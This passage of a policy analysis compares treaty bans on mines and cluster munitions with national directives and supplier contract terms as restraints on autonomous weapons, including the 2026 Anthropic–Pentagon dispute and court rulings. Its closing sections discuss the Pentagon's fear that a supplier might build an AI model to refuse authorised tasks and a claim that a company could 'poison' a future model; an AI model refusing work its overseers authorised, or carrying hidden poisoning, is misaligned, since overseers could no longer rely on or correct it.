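Egypt and Iran, which remain outside the mine ban, still use that last argument, complaining that states negotiated the ban outside the UN, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly report of the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions. This is a reason to prefer the General Assembly, where resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed easily. But a vote to negotiate outside the CCW would probably win fewer supporters than those resolutions, because some governments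 voted for them on the understanding that the talks would stay in Geneva.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* lists the governments most likely to join. Members would probably include most of Latin America, many African and Pacific states, and European countries such as Austria and Ireland. Russia, the United States, Israel and India would almost certainly stay out. France, Germany and Britain are harder to predict. They joined both earlier bans, but by joining this one they would give up weapons that their main adversary is developing.

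Support for negotiations also does not reliably predict which states will join a treaty. Brazil is one of the seven sponsors of a protocol on autonomous weapons, yet it never joined the cluster munition convention. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists Brazil among 17 countries that produce cluster munitions or have not ruled out producing them.

### What the members gave up

Parties to the mine ban may "never under any circumstances" use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on them or comes close. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and they cannot opt out of any of these duties when they join. By late 2025, 94 parties had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to ICBL-CMC. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines by more than fifteen years.

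The cluster munition convention has 112 parties. The 42 that had stocks to declare have destroyed them all, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million small bombs (DanChurchAid, *New report*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) finds no confirmed use by any party since states adopted the convention in 2008.

Some of this would have happened anyway, because many members never had the weapons or did not want them. But Britain had fired cluster munitions in Iraq only five years before it agreed to the ban. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined the mine ban in 2012 and destroyed its stockpile of about a million mines within four years. Both countries gave up weapons their armies had planned to use, which is better evidence of a treaty's effect than anything in the record of voluntary promises on satellites or drones.

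The bans have done less to restrain armed groups. Improvised mines, many of which such groups make from cheap materials, caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same difficulty restraining a militia that assembled its own drones.

### What the outsiders did

Global Rift claims that the mine ban made anti-personnel mines shameful and that "even the major holdouts largely avoided using" them for years. This is roughly true of the United States. From the end of the 1991 Gulf War until at least 2024, its only known use of these mines was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. It isn't true of Russia, which laid mines in Chechnya soon after the treaty entered into force, or of India and Pakistan, which mined long stretches of their border during a crisis in 2001 and 2002.

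| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Almost no use since 1991; sent mines to Ukraine in 2024 | Last confirmed use in 2009; sent them to Ukraine at least seven times in 2023 and 2024 |
| Russia | Heavy use in Ukraine, with at least 13 types of mine | Heavy use in Ukraine |
| China | No known recent use; on the 2025 list of possible producers | No known use; evidence of production in 2025 or 2026 |

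China has not fought a war since the treaties were adopted, so its record is little evidence either way. Russia's record is the most discouraging, because it has used both weapons on a large scale when it found them useful. In 2024, 173 states voted for the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the mine ban, and only Russia voted against it.

Production and trade changed more than use did. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. In 2025, ICBL-CMC listed only 12 and thought only four of them (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) were actively making or developing mines. Open trade in mines had almost stopped by the late 1990s, which probably limited proliferation because countries without a mine industry could no longer easily buy mines abroad.

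The convention banning cluster munitions has not stopped some countries outside it from making and transferring them. Human Rights Watch found evidence that nine such countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, were making them in the year to mid-2026. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* counts the American transfers to Ukraine, which began in July 2023, when Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells. In 2026 the United States and Türkiye disclosed plans to send more.

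A treaty can also put pressure on outsiders through their allies. Norway and Britain, both members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, had the United States remove its cluster munitions from their territory. But the pressure was limited, because the convention lets members fight alongside states that use the weapon. American cluster munitions later crossed Germany, another member, on their way to Ukraine. If European governments joined a treaty on autonomous weapons, they would very likely insist on a similar clause so that they could keep operating with American forces.

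### American policy on landmines

The United States has changed its policy on anti-personnel mines with almost every president since the treaty.

| Year | President | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Congress stopped exports |
| 1997–98 | Bill Clinton | Refused to sign the ban, then aimed to join by 2006 if the army found alternatives |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Dropped the aim of joining, but gave up mines without a self-destruct timer from 2010 |
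| 2014 | Barack Obama | Ended production and gave up use outside the Korean peninsula |
| 2020 | Donald Trump | Allowed commanders to use self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Joe Biden | Restored the limits of 2014 |
| 2024 | Joe Biden | Sent mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Donald Trump | Cancelled the limits of 2022 |

The 2022 policy came closest to the treaty. In it, the Biden administration promised that, outside the context of Korea, it would not help anyone with "any activity that would be prohibited by the Ottawa Convention". It thus used a treaty the United States had rejected as a standard for its own conduct. Two years later, it announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, a party to that treaty. ICBL-CMC points out that the transfers contradicted the policy and seemingly also reversed the 1992 export moratorium.

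The latest change came in December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled Biden's limits and ordered a new policy without geographical restrictions, according to the Washington Post. None of the changes after 1992 required the agreement of Congress or another government.

### Stigma or usefulness?

The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that smaller states can change how great powers behave through a treaty that the great powers reject. His two main cases are the mine ban and the International Criminal Court. In his account, a clear rule with wide membership changes what governments regard as normal conduct. A state outside the treaty then has to explain why it needs the weapon. If it cares about its standing, it narrows its exceptions and moves some of its policy towards the rule without joining.

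American policy between 1997 and 2022 fits this fairly well. Presidents of both parties felt obliged to give up some kinds of mines, and each justified the exceptions he kept. Policy on cluster munitions was similar. Weeks after states adopted the Dublin text in 2008, the Pentagon announced that from the end of 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their small bombs unexploded. It abandoned this deadline in 2017.

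A sceptic would say that armies stopped using anti-personnel mines because they no longer needed them. American forces since 1991 have mostly been on the attack or on patrol, and a minefield would have obstructed their own movements. In 1996 fifteen retired American generals and admirals, including the commander in the Gulf War, publicly told Clinton that the armed forces could do without the mines. The exceptions also fit this explanation. The United States kept mines for Korea, where it might have to hold a fixed line against a large army, and it sent them to Ukraine when Russian infantry was advancing. The export ban is also a problem for Bower's argument, because it came five years before the treaty, although the campaign against mines had already begun.

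However, the usefulness of mines changed little when Trump or Biden took office, so some of the reversals must reflect how much each administration cared about the disapproval of others.

The two explanations can be combined. Suppose a government loses 2 points of reputation for using a certain weapon if no treaty exists, and 5 if one does. The treaty changes the decision only of a government that values using the weapon at between 2 and 5 points, because one that values it less would not use it anyway and one that values it more would use it regardless. The United States in Iraq was probably near the bottom of this scale, Russia in Ukraine is near the top, and Finland in 2012 was in between.

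On this view, the argument from usefulness is stronger for the great powers, and Bower's is stronger for other states. The mine ban seems to have changed American policy slightly, but there is no clear example of a great power going without mines in a battle where its commanders badly wanted them.

### The withdrawals

States have withdrawn from weapons treaties six times since 2025, as the banned weapons became more valuable to them. Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munition convention. Then, on 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban, and two weeks later Finland announced that it was preparing to leave too.

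| State | Treaty | Notice | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls the withdrawals from the mine ban the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The ban still had 162 parties in November 2026, including Norway, which also borders Russia and has criticised the decision to leave.

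All six withdrawals were lawful. Each government obtained its parliament's approval, then notified the UN and gave its reasons. Under both treaties, a withdrawal takes effect after six months. As under the CCW, it cannot take effect while the state is at war. Lithuania said it needed cluster munitions to deter and resist a Russian attack. In March 2025 the four ministers wrote that military threats had "significantly increased" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice".

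Their own armies had been less worried. ICBL-CMC reports that the Latvian armed forces advised against leaving the mine ban in January 2024, because they had more modern and effective weapons. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was currently no military need to withdraw. The Finnish forces had written in 2022 that they did not regard mines as a critical capability. Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat when he announced the plan to leave.

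So the withdrawals do not show that mines had become indispensable. Governments may have wanted to show Russia that they were ready to fight, or to keep an option they might need later. The rule about armed conflict gave them a reason to hurry, since a state that waits until it is attacked can no longer leave lawfully. Withdrawing together also made it easier, because no single country had to take all the criticism. ICBL-CMC admits that the other parties' public reaction was "relatively muted".

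Ukraine had waited too long to leave the mine ban treaty, so in July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the end of the war, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine's government argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can sometimes release a state from a treaty. ICBL-CMC replies that this rule does not apply in wartime, but that is an overstatement, because the law of treaties leaves open how hostilities affect a treaty. Its better argument is that a ban on mines "under any circumstances" was obviously meant to apply in wars, whoever started them. The UN and Canada also reject the suspension, but nobody has forced Ukraine to reverse it. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the monitors found Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines.

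Binding law evidently slowed down the five neighbours of Russia that wanted to leave the mine ban. They had destroyed their stocks while they were members, they had to defend their decision in public, and they remained bound for another six months. The United States faced none of these obstacles when it let its Political Declaration on military AI lapse. But the mine ban's legal force did not stop any of the five from leaving, and Ukraine suspended the treaty when it could not leave. A treaty on autonomous weapons would come under the same pressure, probably in the same countries.

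### Why autonomous weapons would be harder

Breaches of a treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to prove than breaches of the landmine ban, because a drone's wreckage rarely shows whether it chose its own target. Mines can be photographed, and their age can be evidence of a breach. When Thai soldiers were injured on the Cambodian border in July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow party to the ban, of laying new mines. Cambodia said they were left over from earlier wars. A British mine expert examined pictures of mines that the Thai army had recovered and concluded that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia still denies the charge, but outsiders could judge the evidence.

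Victims of autonomous weapons are also harder to identify. The campaign against mines could show farmers and children who had lost their legs years after a war, and the cause was clear. Someone wounded by a drone in Ukraine usually can't tell whether a pilot was steering it. The injury would be the same either way, so much of the public may not see why one drone is worse than the other. Bower's mechanism depends on other governments being able to embarrass the state that uses the weapon, which is hard if they can't show that it was autonomous.

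Destroying a stockpile also restrains an army for longer than deleting software does. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have left the mine ban and now plan to make new mines, but that takes factories, money and time, so the ban still restrains them somewhat. An army that had removed an autonomous mode from its drones could reinstall it in an afternoon.

Finally, autonomous weapons are probably worth more to armies than mines were. The generals of 1996 could recommend giving up mines because other weapons did much the same job, but jamming can leave an army with no good substitute for autonomous drones. On the earlier example's scale, most major powers would already be above 5. A treaty could still restrain members that are at peace and make exports harder, especially exports of large systems from European manufacturers.

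A narrower treaty might attract more states. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people has the clearest moral appeal and would not cover missile defences or radar-hunting drones. But pilots in Ukraine already use small drones to hunt individual soldiers, so both armies there would probably resist even this ban.

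## Do national directives and suppliers' terms restrain a military?

A government can limit its own autonomous weapons without a treaty, and a company can refuse to let a military use its software in them. No state at the Geneva talks can veto either kind of limit. The best-documented examples are a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 and two contract terms over which the Pentagon broke with the AI company Anthropic in early 2026.

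### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead a weapon to attack unintended targets, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The drafters considered software errors, lost communications and hacking among the possible causes. The current version dates from January 2023.

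The central rule in both versions of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is that weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". American diplomats have explained that this judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so it need not concern the individual target. Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt rocket launchers in one valley for an hour, knowing from tests how often it mistakes a van for a launcher. The commander may have exercised enough judgement without seeing any of the targets.

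A weapon that selects its own targets normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Three officials must agree each time: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary in charge of research (before development) or acquisition (before fielding). They check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander has set and, if it cannot, will stop its attack or ask for instructions. They also examine the legal review and the testing plans.

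| Weapon | Senior review under the 2023 version? |
|---|---|
| Drone whose operator picks every target | No |
| Gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles while an operator watches | No |
| Similar gun that defends an uncrewed vessel | No, a new exemption in 2023 |
| Jammer that picks enemy radars itself and does no physical damage | No |
| Loitering munition that searches for its own targets | Yes |
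| Drone that selects people as targets | Yes |

Most of the exemptions cover weapons that armed forces have used for decades. The one for uncrewed vessels and vehicles could become more important, because a military that fields them in large numbers will want to protect them.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but not the legal review. The directive sets no test for urgency. In a major war, when officials would be most tempted to skip the senior review, almost any new drone could qualify for a waiver.

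### Why the directive is not a ban

The directive does not forbid any type of weapon. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, it said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. A drone that hunts soldiers by itself could pass the review if the three officials approved it.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive grew from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon added its ethical principles for AI, a working group and a flowchart that shows officials which weapons need approval, but no major new limits. The Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure was meant to make it easier to get autonomous weapons approved. If so, confusion about the 2012 version may have restrained the armed forces more than its rules did, since an officer who is unsure whether a weapon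 is allowed may well propose a different one.

It is hard to tell how much the review restrains anyone. The Pentagon does not publish the results, so outsiders don't know how many weapons have failed or whether designers changed any to pass. The officials who decide also belong to the department that wants the weapons. Still, the review makes named people responsible for approving a weapon and requires its developers to test it, which is more than any political declaration has achieved.

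### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum instructing the military and the security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, it also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that.

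The deadline fell on 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and no new version appears to have been published by early December. A law of December 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress might learn of a new version before the public does.

We therefore cannot say what, if anything, has changed. CSIS wants a wider definition that also covers the software that commands drones, because officials still tend to apply the directive only to the drone itself. This would bring more systems under review, but CSIS does not intend it to slow autonomy down. It argues that Russia is already learning from fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

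The memorandum does require AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people must be able to monitor and correct them. But given its general aim and the Pentagon's plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a faster review seems more likely than a stricter one.

### Britain's policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in June 2022. It sounds stricter than the American directive, because the ministry considers it unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But the ministry itself decides what involvement suits the context, just as the Pentagon decides what judgement is "appropriate" under the American directive.

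Britain has also avoided defining autonomous weapons. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition, and the government declined. British military doctrine from 2017 had described an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent and direction", a standard no existing weapon met. That definition made it easy for the Ministry of Defence to say it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons.

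The American policy contains no prohibition, but it has a usable definition and a procedure, so an official in Washington can at least tell whether a loitering munition needs approval. The British policy has something like a prohibition but doesn't define its key term, so the answer in London depends on how the ministry interprets that term.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public record of the later dispute. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon evidently accepted these terms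 at first, since it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given how serious a mistake could be. In a public statement on 26 February, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. He went further in objecting to surveillance, arguing that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law was not written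 to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the department did not want mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or autonomous weapons "without human involvement". The assurance about weapons was weaker than it may sound, because under Directive 3000.09 a person can be involved in launching a weapon that then picks its own targets. Anthropic's term would have kept Claude out of such a weapon.

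The two sides mainly disagreed about who should decide. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, or he would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

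The government's most concrete complaint was about a meeting in December 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him there that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to make such a call during an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

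### The supply-chain designation in court

Anthropic did not accept. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

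The Pentagon could have ended the contract through ordinary procurement channels. Instead, it chose a supply-chain law that the government rarely uses, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out. It also relied on a second such law, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2011 defence procurement rule on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
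| Early decision | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: declined to suspend the designation |
| Main decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two judges to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, violating the constitutional right to free speech. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might switch off Claude in the middle of an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Government lawyers then argued that the company might "poison" a future version, but they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

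The judges in Washington were more deferential. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war, on Iran, had begun the day after Hegseth's announcement. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

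Katsas had given part of his reasoning at the May hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He said AI changes so quickly that the model the Pentagon would need three months later would be "totally different", so knowing that today's Claude was safe would not settle the matter. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

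Katsas's point is fair, but it applies to every AI supplier. Anthropic was different because it had openly refused something. That might make its next model less trustworthy, although a company planning sabotage would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider measures, such as the ban on all business with military contractors. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

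Even a complete court victory for Anthropic would not restore the two limits. Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and no court has suggested that it must buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The company said it shared Anthropic's concerns and had secured protections, including its own technical safeguards. But the contract language OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

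Amodei dismissed the safeguards in an internal memo as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, but the clause has an obvious weakness. It refers to department policy, and the relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each target. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, so the supplier's limit can disappear without anyone amending the contract.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reportedly agreed to "all lawful use" a few days earlier, and Google reportedly accepted similar terms in April. As with arms exports, a supplier that refuses mostly loses the sale to a competitor.

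Google once refused more than Anthropic did. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting software later used in Iran. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both promises from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by saying that democracies should lead AI development amid global competition. OpenAI had already deleted a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024.

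### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The case for Anthropic starts from freedom of contract. A company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it thinks unsafe, and it often knows better than the buyer where the product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. He also repeatedly offered to help replace Claude if the Pentagon preferred another supplier, so the Pentagon would not have to accept Anthropic's limits.

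The case for the government is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that an army can't plan properly if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. A company could also abuse such power, for example by refusing to support a war its owners disliked.

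This argument is stronger when there are fewer suppliers. If only one company made a model good enough to defend against cyberattacks, its terms of use would amount to national policy. To avoid this, CSIS would have the armed forces own the software that commands their drones, which would protect the forces from "CEO-level decisions". But in February 2026 Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

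The two principles conflict less than the dispute suggests. A supplier can refuse a use without deciding how the country fights, if the government knows the terms in advance and can buy elsewhere. A government can insist on its own terms by declining to buy. On this view, Anthropic's limits seem legitimate, and so does the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude. A requirement to call the company during an operation, or a ban on unrelated business with anyone who also supplies the military, would be much harder to defend.

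The appeals court's ruling makes refusal riskier. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable. Other companies may now decide it is safer never to propose a limit.

### How much did the limits restrain?

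| Limit | How long it lasted | Who ended it or could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's promise on weapons | Under seven years, to February 2025 | Google |
| Anthropic's two contract terms | About two years, to early 2026 | The Pentagon, by changing supplier |
| British policy | Since June 2022 | The Ministry of Defence |
| Directive 3000.09 | Since November 2012, with a revision due | The Pentagon or the president |

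The directive has lasted longest, probably because it is the least restrictive. It lets an administration build any weapon after a review, and four administrations have kept it. Google kept its promise while it lost little by refusing military work, and dropped the promise when competition grew.

Anthropic is the only one of the three companies that kept its limits under direct pressure, but those limits probably restrained the Pentagon very little. The drones in Ukraine that choose their own targets run small image-recognition programs, which an army can get without a large language model like Claude. Anthropic's terms also did not restrict decision support, so Claude could help propose targets as long as people approved them.

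Anthropic also could not have detected a breach. According to the California court, the limits were purely contractual, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. It could have built a model that refused to direct a weapon, and that limit would have worked without inspection. But the appeals court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear such a refusal, so making a limit more effective also strengthens the argument for treating the supplier as a risk.

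### What legislation could add

A law would probably last longer than a directive or a supplier's terms, since a president cannot repeal one alone. The 1992 moratorium on exporting landmines, for example, outlasted several changes of presidential policy. A law would also answer Thayer's objection, because elected representatives, rather than a supplier, would set the limit.

So far Congress has mostly asked for information. It must be notified of changes to the directive, and a law of December 2024 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved further rules, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

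Congress could write the senior review into law and make any waiver expire after, say, 90 days unless Congress extended it. It could refuse to fund weapons that select people as targets, which would be a real prohibition and fairly easy to apply through budgets and contracts. It could also bar the Pentagon from punishing a supplier that openly refuses a use, beyond no longer buying from it. A law that merely repeated the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would be harder to repeal than the directive but would restrain the armed forces no more than it does.
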